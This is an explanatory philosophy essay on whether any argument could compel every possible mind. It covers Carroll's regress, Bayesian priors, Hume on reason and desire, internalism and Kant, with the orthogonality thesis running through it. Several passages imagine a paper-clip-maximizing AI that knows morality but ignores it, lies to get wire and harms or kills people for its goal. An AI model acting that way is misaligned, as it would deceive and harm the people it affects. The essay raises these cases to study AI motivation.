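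One reader objected that a superintelligent AI would easily notice that the Pebblesorters liked primes, so it wouldn't make heaps of 8 if they had told it to make "correct" heaps. This is true if the AI's goal is to make whatever heaps the Pebblesorters consider correct, but Biko's AI has a different goal. It could know that 91 isn't prime, and exactly how much heaps of 91 would upset future Pebblesorters, and still make those heaps.

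Another reader thought the parable supported the Heap Relativists, since there is obviously no right way to sort pebbles, but added that a clever enough AI might find an absolute morality if one exists. The parable can't rule this out. It works because we can all see that a mind could understand prime numbers without wanting to build prime heaps. A moral realist, who believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, can agree about the pebbles but deny that cruelty is similar.

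## Are logic and induction in the same position as morality?

In 2013, Chris Hallquist heard that somebody had cited Yudkowsky's claim, that no argument compels every possible mind, as a decisive refutation of moral realism. He thought this was a mistake, and in a LessWrong post that November, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, he pointed out that the claim covers mathematics and science as well as morality.

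Hallquist's example is young-earth creationism, the belief that God made the Earth only a few thousand years ago. A possible mind could keep this belief whatever evidence it saw and however long it lived. This possibility used to disturb him, but it stopped bothering him because it gives nobody a reason to doubt that the Earth has a definite age. If unpersuadable minds don't make the age of the Earth a matter of opinion, they can't by themselves make morality one either.

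This argument removes one objection to moral realism but gives no reason to believe that moral realism is true. Geologists can cite rocks and radioactive decay as evidence for the age of the Earth, but moral realists still have to say what counts as evidence in ethics.

Another LessWrong user told Hallquist that mathematics and science obviously have universally compelling arguments. Hallquist replied by describing possible minds that even the best arguments in those subjects would not persuade, starting with one that rejects a basic rule of logic. Some of his readers thought that people who make this claim only mean arguments that would persuade any sane mind.

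### Achilles and the Tortoise

Modus ponens is the rule that lets you infer "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagined trying to argue somebody into using it.

The Tortoise accepts two statements from a proof by Euclid:

(A) If two things each equal a third, they also equal one another.

(B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal the same third length.

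The Tortoise doesn't yet accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. So Achilles asks him to accept another statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and has Achilles write it in a notebook, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

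The Tortoise has enough premises but doesn't draw the conclusion from them. Achilles keeps adding more, which doesn't help because accepting a premise is different from drawing a conclusion from it.

In *Created Already In Motion* (1 July 2008), Yudkowsky concluded that a mind must already be making inferences before any argument can move it. He calls such a built-in step a "dynamic", something a mind does rather than a sentence it stores. One reader objected that the mind would need a second dynamic telling it to use the first, then a third, and so on. The reply was that dynamics "don't say things; they do things", so a mind needs no further instruction to use them, just as a stone needs no instruction to fall.

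Yudkowsky extended the lesson from belief to action with an invented word, "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that pulling a toddler off a train track is fuzzle, and that a toddler is on the track. It still won't pull the toddler off unless it is built to do what it considers fuzzle. Adding the belief that one ought to do what is fuzzle won't help, for the same reason that adding premise C didn't help Achilles persuade the Tortoise.

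Logic and morality are alike to this extent, but a mind without modus ponens is much worse off, because it could hardly plan anything. A mind that ignores which actions are fuzzle could still plan brilliantly if it were built to carry out whatever actions make more paper clips.

Carroll's regress also doesn't show that our own starting point is a good one. As a later reader of Yudkowsky's post complained, having to start somewhere doesn't make it the right place to start. This is easy to overlook with modus ponens, which almost nobody doubts, but more obvious when people interpret the same evidence using different assumptions.

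### Three people and a barrel

In his post on persuasion, reprinted on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines somebody drawing four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One reasoner gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red, and another gives 2/7. Yudkowsky doesn't say what the second reasoner believes about the barrel, but it is easy to find a belief that gives this answer.

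Lena has no idea what proportion of the balls is red, so she treats every proportion from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the proportion is p, the chance of drawing four red balls and then a white one is p⁴(1 − p). She averages p over all the possible proportions, giving more weight to those that made her observations more likely. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, this gives

∫ p · p⁴(1 − p) dp ÷ ∫ p⁴(1 − p) dp = 1/42 ÷ 1/30 = 5/7

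The general result is Laplace's rule of succession. After R red balls and W white ones, the probability that the next ball is red is

(R + 1) ÷ (R + W + 2)

Sam knows that the barrel began with six red balls and six white ones, and that drawn balls are not put back. After five draws, two of the seven remaining balls are red, so he puts the probability that the next ball is red at 2/7.

Mona believes that a monkey filled the barrel and had a 1/4 chance of picking a red ball each time, whatever it had picked before. So she can learn nothing about one ball from the others, and always puts the chance of red at 1/4. Yudkowsky used this example in *Inductive Bias* (April 2007), borrowing the monkey from the physicist E. T. Jaynes.

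| Probability that the next ball is red | Lena | Sam | Mona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any draw | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| After one red | 2/3 | 5/11 | 1/4 |
| After four reds and one white | 5/7 | 2/7 | 1/4 |
| After six reds | 7/8 | 0 | 1/4 |

All three obey Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. They disagree because they have different priors, the probabilities each assigned before seeing the evidence.

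Lena and Sam agree about the first ball but update in opposite directions after seeing it, so a prior must contain more than a guess about the first draw. In *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, Yudkowsky treats a prior as an assignment of probabilities to every possible sequence of draws. Lena gives two reds in a row a probability of 1/3, while Sam gives it 5/22. Yudkowsky adds that Bayes's rule guarantees that beliefs are consistent with one another, but not that they are correct.

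Yudkowsky used the monkey to illustrate a "maximum-entropy" prior, which is roughly one that spreads probability as evenly as possible, and said that a mind with such a prior never learns anything. A reader commenting on badger's *[SEQ RERUN] Inductive Bias* (2011) objected that the monkey prior isn't a maximum-entropy prior. The reader was right, because a 1/4 chance of red favours white. Whether a mind with an evenly spread prior can learn also depends on what the probability is spread over. Lena spreads hers evenly over proportions and learns quickly, but if she spread it evenly over sequences of draws, she would treat each ball like the toss of a fair coin and learn nothing about the next one.

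All three people could be reasonable. Sam is right if he packed the barrel himself, and Mona is right if she watched the monkey. The harder case is a mind that has such a prior only because somebody built it that way.

### The mind that expects its luck to change

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky describes minds that treat everything rather as Sam treats the barrel. The more often something has happened, the less they expect it to happen again. You can get a simple mind of this sort by turning Laplace's rule upside down, so that its probability of red is

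(W + 1) ÷ (R + W + 2)

After four reds and one white, the upside-down rule gives red a chance of 2/7, as Sam does. After six reds, Sam is certain that the next ball is white, while the rule still gives red a chance of 1/8. If the barrel never runs out and 80% of the draws are red, the probability of red for a mind using this rule will settle near 20%.

Yudkowsky imagines asking these minds why they keep using a rule that always fails. They reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" By their own rule, a long series of failures is a sign that success is coming.

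We defend induction, which is reasoning from what has happened to what will happen, in an uncomfortably similar way. We trust it because it has worked in the past, which is itself an inductive argument. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, has the same problem. In *A Priori*, Yudkowsky considers the theory that the razor works until 8 October 2007 and then stops. On that date, this theory fitted all the evidence as well as the simpler theory that the razor keeps working, and you could prefer the simpler one only by using the razor.

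Yudkowsky accepts that we have to judge our ways of thinking by using them, but he denies that this makes every circular argument acceptable. If you write on a piece of paper that everything on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams, you can't explain how the paper could have come to be right. But we can explain why our brains are somewhat reliable. Natural selection would quickly have eliminated animals that expected the opposite of whatever usually happened.

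This explanation also relies on induction, so it wouldn't persuade an anti-inductive mind, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it would. He says he wants to get as close to the truth as he can, and doesn't need to win an argument with a philosopher who has no assumptions.

There are limits to how anti-inductive a mind can be. To defend its rule by its record, it has to trust its memory of that record. But its memory has presumably usually been right, so by its own rule it should expect its memory to be wrong now. A mind also can't prefer more complicated theories without limit. There are infinitely many possible theories, and their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so the probabilities must eventually shrink as the theories get more complicated. The mind could still prefer the most complicated theory on a short list.

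### How long can two minds go on disagreeing?

In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two reasoners with different priors will eventually agree about the future if they see the same evidence and their priors agree about which events are possible. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) explain the condition on priors this way in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”*.

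QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that the condition can hold in one direction or in both. If my prior gives probability zero to every event that yours does, I should be certain, by my own probabilities, that our forecasts will come together, even about the distant future. For you to be certain of this too, your prior must also give probability zero to every event that mine does.

Lena and Mona don't meet the condition. With a bottomless barrel, they could keep drawing for ever. Mona is certain that the long-run proportion of red balls will be exactly 1/4. Lena gives this exact value a probability of zero, because it is one point among infinitely many. If the proportion turns out to be 7/10, Lena's forecasts will approach 7/10 while Mona's stay at 1/4.

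If the proportion really is 1/4, Lena's forecast for the next ball will approach Mona's even though the condition fails. This kind of agreement is weaker and covers only the near future. Lehrer and Smorodinsky studied it in *Compatible Measures and Merging*.

Mona could avoid being stuck by giving a 1% probability to Lena's view of the barrel. She would then not rule out anything Lena considers possible, so Lena could be certain that Mona's forecasts would eventually match hers. Seeing four reds and one white would raise that 1% to about 10%.

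Stewart and Nielsen (2018), in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, note that Bayesians answer the complaint that their priors are subjective by citing theorems that show initial differences are temporary, at least between people whose priors are similar enough. This is reassuring about disagreements between scientists, but it doesn't help with minds-in-general, since somebody could build a mind that gives zero probability to whatever you hope to teach it. The original theorem also gives no limit on how long agreement can take.

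A more ambitious response is to look for one prior that any mind could use for any subject. In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed one that favours simple patterns. AIXI, the idealised agent that Yudkowsky placed near the edge of his map, relies on it. Each computer program that would produce a pattern adds 2⁻ⁿ to that pattern's probability, where n is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the program's contribution.

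The length of a program depends on which machine runs it. If a program of c bits can translate from one machine's language to another's, changing machines can reduce a pattern's probability by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. Translators exist in both directions between any two general-purpose machines, so neither version of the prior rules out anything that the other allows, which is what the merging theorem requires.

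But c can be as large as you like. If it is 10, the factor is 1,024, and ten observations that each double the odds would offset it. If it is a million, you would need a million such observations. You could design a machine on which the shortest program that fits the Sun's past behaviour predicts that it will not rise tomorrow. Solomonoff's method therefore still requires a choice of prior, which is made by choosing the machine.

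### Where the comparison breaks down

Two hypothetical AIs both want paper clips. One is anti-inductive, so it keeps looking for wire in a warehouse that has been empty every time, and it never makes a clip. The other reasons as well as a good engineer and makes millions of clips.

You can criticise the anti-inductive AI by its own standard, because it wants paper clips and its methods don't produce them. The other AI isn't failing at anything it cares about, and telling it that people matter more than paper clips wouldn't change that. Some of Hallquist's readers drew a similar contrast between a creationist, who is wrong about the Earth, and a paper-clip maximizer, which can know what humans call moral and not care.

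This is the main weakness in the comparison between induction and morality. It gives moral sceptics another reason to treat the two subjects differently, but it doesn't refute Hallquist's original argument, which was only that a subject isn't a matter of opinion just because some minds can't be persuaded about it.

The contrast is less sharp for isolated mistakes. Hallquist mentions minds that get along well in general but are "irredeemably crazy on particular questions". A creationist who repairs bicycles is wrong about the age of the Earth, but the mistake may never interfere with the mechanic's aims, so the fault in the belief must lie elsewhere. A moral realist could likewise say that the second AI is mistaken about what is worth wanting, even though the mistake doesn't lead it to make fewer clips.

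The realist has more trouble with the explanation from natural selection. An animal that looked for food only where it had never found any would starve, so we can see why evolution produced brains that learn from experience. But the philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution would have made us care about our children whether or not there were any moral truths independent of our attitudes. If she is right, a realist needs another explanation of how our moral beliefs came to be true.

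### Companions in guilt

In *The Normative Web* (2007), the philosopher Terence Cuneo used the comparison to argue that moral facts exist, which is more than Hallquist claimed. He compared moral facts with epistemic facts, which are facts about what we have reason to believe. He argued that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts either. Since he held that there are epistemic facts, he concluded that there are moral facts too.

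Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument, because it defends something suspicious by showing that something respectable has the same features. Many people find it strange that a moral fact could give you a reason to act regardless of what you want. Cuneo replies that epistemic facts are just as strange. A smoker has reason to believe that smoking causes cancer, even if they would rather not. Somebody who rejects all facts that give reasons regardless of what people want also has to say that nobody has any reason to believe there are no moral facts.

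On this view, the creationist mechanic has a reason to change his mind even though his mistake doesn't harm anything he cares about. The anti-inductive AI's thinking likewise has something wrong with it beyond failing to get the AI what it wants.

Christopher Cowie replied in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work* (2014) that the two premises of such arguments are in tension. Cuneo needs epistemic facts to be very like moral facts but much harder to doubt. The more closely they resemble moral facts, though, the more reason a moral sceptic has to doubt them too. If we protect them by making them less mysterious, they no longer resemble moral facts closely enough for the argument to work.

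Once Lena has her prior about the barrel, 5/7 follows by arithmetic, and a moral sceptic can accept that without believing in any strange facts about reasons. But arithmetic doesn't determine which prior she should start with. Schwarz points out in *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors* that, on some priors, everything you have seen is strong evidence that John McCain won the 2008 American presidential election. If such a prior is wrong for everybody, whatever they want, then its wrongness looks a lot like the facts that moral sceptics reject.

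According to *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Jaynes held that any given state of information allows only one correct prior. A moral sceptic could reply that the McCain prior leads to false beliefs in our world, and that calling it "wrong" adds nothing to that. This reply avoids positing mysterious facts about reasons, but it doesn't tell anyone how to choose a prior before they know what the world is like.

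### How could anyone discover that a prior is wrong?

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), the computer engineer Wei Dai finds it puzzling that people can criticise their own priors. Humans once had no concept of probability, but they developed Bayes's rule and Solomonoff's prior, and then began to suspect that both were wrong or incomplete. Dai thinks that an AI built to maximize expected utility with Solomonoff's prior could be highly intelligent and still never discover that the prior was wrong.

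For example, suppose somebody found a box that could determine, for every program, whether it would ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this, and Solomonoff's prior gives probability only to worlds that a program could produce. So the AI would keep looking for a program that explained the box, however many correct answers the box gave. A human might instead wonder whether the world contained something that no program could imitate.

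Dai doesn't explain where a good prior comes from. He suggests three reasons why humans might be able to do this sort of philosophy. Nearly all possible minds may have the ability, with utility maximizers as odd exceptions. Evolution may have produced it as a side effect of something else, or we may have been lucky. If the first suggestion is right, minds in general have something important in common. Dai says he doesn't know how to tell which one is right.

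Dai thinks rationality and morality are similar in that both are about what one ought to do, and a utility maximizer wouldn't try to answer questions about either or be persuaded by our answers. But he also sees a difference. If Solomonoff's prior is wrong, the error doesn't seem to depend on anything peculiar to humans, so an AI that can't see it seems defective. In ethics, he finds it hard to improve on Yudkowsky's view that "morality" refers to a very complicated standard in human minds.

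Dai asks whether this intuition about the defective AI is correct and how we could tell, but he leaves both questions open. A vote among possible minds wouldn't settle them, since the AI would vote for its own prior.

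## How much depends on Hume's view of reason and desire?

Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason alone never moves anyone to act. If he was right, an AI that wants only paper clips could reason perfectly and never come to care about people. Yudkowsky's claim that no argument persuades every possible mind doesn't depend on this, because it also covers minds that reason badly. Hume's view matters for the stronger claim that even a perfectly rational mind could know everything about morality and ignore it.

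### Reason and the passions

The argument comes from Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume thought reasoning could only work out how ideas are related, as in mathematics, or discover what causes what, and that neither moves us unless we already care about something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts. Learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to us if we are indifferent to both.

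Hume thought it followed that reason can't hold a desire back either. Only an opposing impulse could do that, and reason can't produce one. He concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions", using "passion" to mean any desire or emotion.

Hume also argued that a passion such as thirst can't be false because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent the world. He allowed that people call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or when they choose means that won't work, but in both cases he blamed the belief. If you long for a fruit because you think it is delicious, the longing stops when you learn that it isn't. Where there is no such mistake, he saw nothing contrary to reason even in preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

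Most people have felt reason restrain them, as when they stay at work on a sunny afternoon. Hume explained this by saying that some passions, such as kindness to children, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. This may be true, but it makes his view hard to test, because whenever someone seems to act on reason alone, Hume can say that the desire was too calm to notice.

### From "is" to "ought"

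Hume's other famous thesis appears later in the *Treatise*, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. He complained that writers on morality begin with statements about what is and then switch, without explanation, to statements about what ought to be. He couldn't see how the second kind could follow from the first. For example, "Arsenic kills people" doesn't imply "You ought not to put arsenic in the tea" unless you add that you ought not to kill people.

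This thesis is about which statements follow from which, whereas the thesis about reason and the passions is about what makes a mind act. You could accept either without the other. If somebody derived "You ought to keep your promises" from the facts of biology, a mind could follow every step and still break its promises. And if no such derivation exists, there could still be a mind that always helps a child it sees in danger.

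In the same part of the book, Hume answered opponents who thought that right and wrong were the same for every rational being, including God. He wrote, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." His opponents would have to prove that moral knowledge influences every well-disposed mind, however much those minds differ in other ways. He thought this was impossible, because we learn what causes what only from experience and shouldn't draw conclusions beyond that experience.

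268 years later, Yudkowsky gave a similar warning about generalising from humans. But Hume's point about experience also applies to his own theory. If observing humans can't show us that moral knowledge moves every mind, it also can't show us that moral knowledge never moves any mind by itself.

### A desire and a belief

The standard modern version of Hume's first thesis is by the philosopher Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. On his account, a motivating reason to do something has two parts:

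motivating reason to do X = desire to do Y + belief that by doing X you would do Y

The desire and the belief must also be suitably connected. If you put a coin in a vending machine, for instance, your motivating reason may consist of a desire to drink some lemonade and a belief that putting the coin in will get you some.

A motivating reason explains what someone does, and it need not be a good reason. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a man wants a gin and tonic and drinks from a glass that he believes contains one, but that contains gin and petrol. His desire and his false belief explain why he drinks, although he has good reason not to. Philosophers call a reason that counts in favour of an action a normative reason.

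Smith's main argument is that beliefs and desires have different "directions of fit". Elizabeth Anscombe, one of the philosophers he credits with the idea, described a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper has butter on his list but buys margarine, his mistake is in what he bought. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's notes. A belief is like the detective's list, because you should change it if it doesn't match the world, while a desire is like the shopper's list, because you try to change the world to match it.

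Having a motive means having a goal, which is something you try to make the world match. Smith concludes that a belief can't be a motive because it has the wrong direction of fit, meaning that a belief is supposed to match the world.

Some philosophers reply that a moral belief can have both directions of fit. They call such a state a "besire", according to *Desire and Motivation*, PhilPapers' guide to the debate. Smith thinks besires are incoherent, because the same state can't both change to fit the facts and persist despite them. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare identify a problem with this argument. When someone believes that racism is wrong and wants there to be less of it, the belief and the desire are about different things, so a single state could include both without contradiction. According to the notes, this leaves Smith with the weaker argument that we don't need to believe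 in besires because we can explain behaviour without them.

### Could a mind know everything and not care?

The claim that a perfectly rational mind could ignore morality needs more than Smith's theory. Here is one way to derive it:

1. Nobody acts without a desire.

2. No belief is a desire or includes one.

3. Reasoning leads to a new desire only if it starts from an old one.

4. So a mind that wanted only paper clips could reason its way to every true belief, including any true moral beliefs, and still not care about people for their own sake.

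It might want to keep some people alive to work in its factory, but only as a means to more clips.

The third step is the controversial one, and it doesn't follow from the first two. Suppose you come to believe that you have a duty to give $200 to Oxfam. You may need a desire to give the money before you will give it, but perhaps the belief can produce that desire. Smith accepts that his theory leaves this open. He compares it to ordinary inference. Believing that it has rained may lead you to believe that the grass is wet without being your motive for believing it. A belief could likewise lead a rational person to a desire without being a motive.

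The philosopher Neil Sinhababu defends a stronger Humean theory that includes the third step. He holds that reasoning can change a desire only if the premises of the reasoning include another desire. The claim about perfectly rational minds depends on a view like this.

Yudkowsky's argument from alteration doesn't depend on Hume's view of reason and desire. Even if believing that somebody is in pain made every rational mind want to help, an engineer could still build a mind with a part that blocks this effect, like the little grey man under the transistor. You need the stronger Humean theory only to claim that a mind could be this indifferent without any fault in its reasoning.

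### The amoralist

The derivation also assumes that a mind can believe an action is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. Moral internalists deny this because they hold that sincerely judging an action wrong necessarily brings some motivation to avoid it, though other motives may outweigh it. Externalists hold that the motivation comes from something else, such as a desire to be good, which a person might lack.

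Philosophers test these views on an imaginary person called the amoralist, such as a burglar who says, "I know burglary is wrong, but that doesn't matter to me at all." He isn't joking or depressed, and he feels no reluctance. An externalist can believe him. An internalist has to say that he does feel some slight reluctance, or that he doesn't really judge burglary to be wrong and is only repeating what other people call it. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who names colours correctly with the help of a machine. We may doubt whether this person fully understands the word "red".

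Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, describes Smith's "moral problem" as a clash between three individually plausible claims: moral judgements express beliefs about objective facts, moral judgements motivate us, and beliefs can't motivate by themselves. Rejecting any one of these claims avoids the clash, and each choice gives a different description of an AI that calls murder wrong but isn't motivated to avoid it.

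| View | Claim it rejects | What is going on in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Externalism | Moral judgements necessarily motivate | It believes murder is wrong and doesn't care |
| Non-cognitivism | Moral judgements express beliefs about objective facts | It has no disapproval of murder to express |
| Anti-Humean internalism | Beliefs can't motivate by themselves | It doesn't really believe murder is wrong |

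Yudkowsky would describe a paper-clip maximizer the way an externalist does. *Moral Motivation*, an essay on the same conflict, reports that many philosophers find the argument for non-cognitivism very convincing.

The table shows that philosophers may agree about everything an AI does and still disagree about whether a moral argument failed to convince it or convinced it without moving it to act. The AI's potential victims are in the same danger either way. But if the anti-Humean internalist is right, an AI that really came to believe murder is wrong would have at least some motivation not to kill.

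Smith accepts a weaker internalism. *Belief, reason, and motivation* (Copp 1997) describes it as the view that a person who believes she is morally required to do something either has some motivation to do it or is "practically irrational". On this view, someone could know she should visit a sick friend but be so depressed that she feels no motivation to go. An AI could also be indifferent, but it would be irrational if it really had the moral belief. Copp argues that Smith's defence of this view fails.

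### What would a fact have to be like to move every mind?

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie used Plato's Form of the Good to illustrate what objective values would have to be like. Knowing the Form would show anyone what to pursue and make them pursue it, whatever desires they happened to have, because the goal would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it.

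Mackie thought that anything like this would be utterly different from everything else in the universe, so he concluded that there are no objective values. Philosophers call this the argument from queerness. The reference article *The Argument from Queerness* divides it into several arguments, each meant to show that a scientific picture of the world has no place for a particular supposed feature of objective values.

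The argument is strong against facts that would move every possible mind. Ordinary facts affect us only because of how we are made. Knowing that a stove is hot makes you keep your hand away because burns hurt you, but a robot with steel hands could know the same thing and touch it. A fact with to-be-pursuedness would have to move even a mind built to ignore it, as the little blue woman who appears from nowhere does in Yudkowsky's example.

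The claim that no argument compels every possible mind is much weaker against moral realism as a whole. An externalist can believe in moral facts without thinking they motivate anyone. Other realists say only that moral facts give everyone a reason to act, whether or not they respond to it. Mackie found that strange too, but Cuneo's comparison of moral reasons with reasons for belief is a possible reply, since nobody thinks good evidence must convince every possible mind.

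### Can a belief produce a desire?

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel accepted that a desire lies behind every intentional action, but argued that we arrive at some desires by deliberating. If you buy food for tomorrow when you aren't hungry, you want to buy it, but that desire may come from seeing that you will need the food rather than from an earlier desire. Nagel thought that seeing another person's need could similarly give you a reason to help.

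He also asked how thirst could make anyone put a coin in a slot. Thirst and a belief about vending machines don't explain the action unless something combines them. Adding a further desire, to take the means to your ends, doesn't help, because something would then have to combine that desire with the thirst and the belief. The regress is like the one in which Achilles kept adding premises for the Tortoise. So even a mind that fits Hume's theory must have some way of forming new desires that isn't itself a desire. This makes it harder to insist that a rational mind can form new desires only by working out the means to old ones.

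Smith replies that Nagel was wrong to describe these beliefs as motives, because a motive has to include a goal. But he doesn't think this refutes Nagel's larger view. He accepts that reason makes some demands on our desires. If you want to buy a Picasso and believe the painting in front of you is one, but have no desire to buy it, something has gone wrong even if all your beliefs are true. Reason might also require you to want to help when you believe you can give somebody what they want. Christine Korsgaard's reply to Hume is also about what reason requires.

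So Smith's theory of motivation doesn't rule out rational criticism of the paper-clip maker. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith rejects his earlier account of how we can rationally criticise what people want for its own sake, and tries to base a better one on what it is to be an agent.

May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, defends Nagel's side by appealing to how people ordinarily explain their actions. Someone who returns a lost wallet may say she did it because she believed it was right, and May argues that the Humean theory rules out some explanations of this kind. A Humean can answer that she also wanted to do what was right and didn't think it worth mentioning. Everyday explanations leave out a lot, so they don't settle whether the desire was there first.

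### Kindness and strawberries

The philosopher John McDowell objects to dividing a kind person's state of mind into a neutral belief and a separate desire. He thinks kind people have a sensitivity, like a sense of sight, to what a situation requires of them. On his view, a kind person and a callous person who look at the same injured man see the situation differently. He adds that for a truly virtuous person, moral reasons can "silence" other reasons. A brave person who sees that she must stay and help doesn't see the danger as a reason to leave, even an outweighed one.

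Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, replies that kindness works much like hunger, which everyone agrees involves a desire. A hungry person notices ripe strawberries, thinks of ways to get them and becomes impatient if the queue is slow. A kind person notices a pedestrian with a broken leg, thinks of ways to help and becomes impatient if her phone takes a long time to start. Seeing the fruit or hearing the man groan strengthens these responses. He explains silencing by saying that people don't weigh things they know they won't get.

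Sinhababu's theory is simpler, since McDowell needs desire to explain hunger and a special sensitivity to explain kindness. But a simple theory of human beings may not cover every mind, since a designer might build one mind that works as Sinhababu describes and another that works as McDowell describes.

McDowell's view also gives little reason to expect that a clever AI will become kind by itself. If kindness depends on a special sensitivity, an AI might lack it. Such an AI could know that the man's leg is broken, how much it hurts and what a kind person would do, without seeing the situation as one that requires it to help.

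### Orthogonality without Hume

Bostrom accepts that Hume's theory would support the orthogonality thesis, because it answers the objection that great intelligence might bring beliefs that necessarily motivate. But he says his thesis doesn't depend on that theory, and gives three ways it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves.

An agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do. A paper-clip-making AI might feel some reluctance to harm people but do it anyway because it wanted clips far more. That couldn't happen if moral beliefs always provided the strongest motive, as knowledge of the Form of the Good would. Such an AI would also care slightly about people, so its final goals would no longer be only about clips.

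Another possibility is that an agent could be extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs in question. If we can grasp moral facts only through a special faculty, such as McDowell's sensitivity, a superintelligent AI that lacked it would miss those facts, though it might still be excellent at physics and strategy.

Bostrom's third suggestion is that someone might build a system so alien that it has nothing clearly like human beliefs or desires. If such a system could steer events towards any given goal, a theory about how beliefs affect people wouldn't apply to it. This is the most speculative of the three suggestions, because nobody has shown that such a system could be highly intelligent.

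Bostrom also considers the possibility that full rationality requires certain preferences. He cites Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because the man could be extremely good at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays whether or not his preference is rational.

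The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, describes the orthogonality thesis as analogous to Hume's view but narrower, since it replaces "reason" and "morality" with "intelligence" and "final goals". He notes that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently. Someone who thinks it would has to not only refute Hume but also show that a bomb couldn't become so good at predicting and planning without acquiring a motive to spare people, and that this motive would be stronger than its goal of exploding.

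## Is it enough for a moral argument to move every rational mind?

Yudkowsky's altered minds don't refute the weaker claim that a good enough moral argument would move every rational mind. But anyone who makes this claim has to explain what "rational" means and why a rational mind couldn't want only paper clips.

### Persuading rocks and persuading sane minds

In the comments on Hallquist's *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, one reader pointed out that people were using "universally compelling" in two senses. In the first sense, an argument has to persuade anything at all, including a rock, and no argument in any subject does that. In the second, it has to persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. The reader thought all such minds would eventually accept something close to modern physics, but that no argument would make a sane and intelligent paper-clip maximizer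 value life or beauty.

Someone else called the second sense a dodge. If "sane" means having whatever features make an argument persuasive, you can make any opinion universal. For example, you could say that every sane mind finds ice cream delicious, and dismiss anyone who disagrees as not sane.

A third reader avoided this circle by defining sanity as a tendency to reach true conclusions from many kinds of evidence. Under this definition, we expect sane minds to use modus ponens only because we think it leads from truths to truths. The definition doesn't mention any particular argument, and we can often apply it by checking whether a mind's predictions come true.

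Another suggestion was to count a mind as sane if it is effective enough to threaten our values. A paper-clip maximizer passes this test, but so does the flu virus, which can't learn mathematics or follow an argument. The test therefore includes things that are dangerous but not open to argument.

Testing whether a mind reaches true conclusions is better, but a paper-clip maximizer could pass that test too, since accurate beliefs about wire and people help it make clips. One reader asked whether the maximizer fails by getting morality wrong, and the reply was that it knows what is moral but doesn't care.

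That reply depends on what "morality" means. A commenter imagined a world where everyone had always spoken one language, called "the Language", until aliens arrived who spoke a different one. If "the Language" names that particular language, the aliens don't have it, but if it means any system of that kind, they do. Similarly, "morality" can mean our values or anybody's values, and in the second sense the maximizer has a morality too.

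Another participant set out the hope behind the second sense in three steps: many possible minds are rational and open to persuasion, AI researchers are trying to build such minds, and someone could express morality as a persuasive argument. He complained that critics kept attacking the first step when the third was much more doubtful. Kant and his followers have tried to supply the missing argument.

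### A law for every rational being

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant held that the duty not to lie applies to all rational beings, not just humans. He therefore refused to base morality on human nature. He thought moral commands apply to you whatever you want, unlike advice such as "Eat less if you want to lose weight."

Kant's best-known test of a principle is whether you could act on it and also will that everyone follow it. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't borrow money this way. So he can't consistently act on his principle while willing that everyone follow it.

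A paper-clip maximizer that tells the same lie to get wire fails the test in the same way. But it might describe its principle as "do whatever makes the most paper clips", which it would want everyone to follow. Whether the maximizer passes depends on which description we use, and philosophers have long argued about how to choose one.

Kant also said that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant roughly the capacity to set ends and choose rationally, so the rule could cover aliens and some AIs. It clearly forbids killing people for the iron in their bodies. But it still doesn't explain why a rational paper-clip maximizer would have to accept the rule.

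### When a good reason fails to move someone

In *Skepticism about practical reason*, Christine Korsgaard (1986) answers the Humean objection that pure reason can't be the basis of morality because it can't motivate anyone. She separates the doubt about whether reason alone tells us to do anything in particular from the doubt about whether it could move us if it did, and argues that the second always depends on the first.

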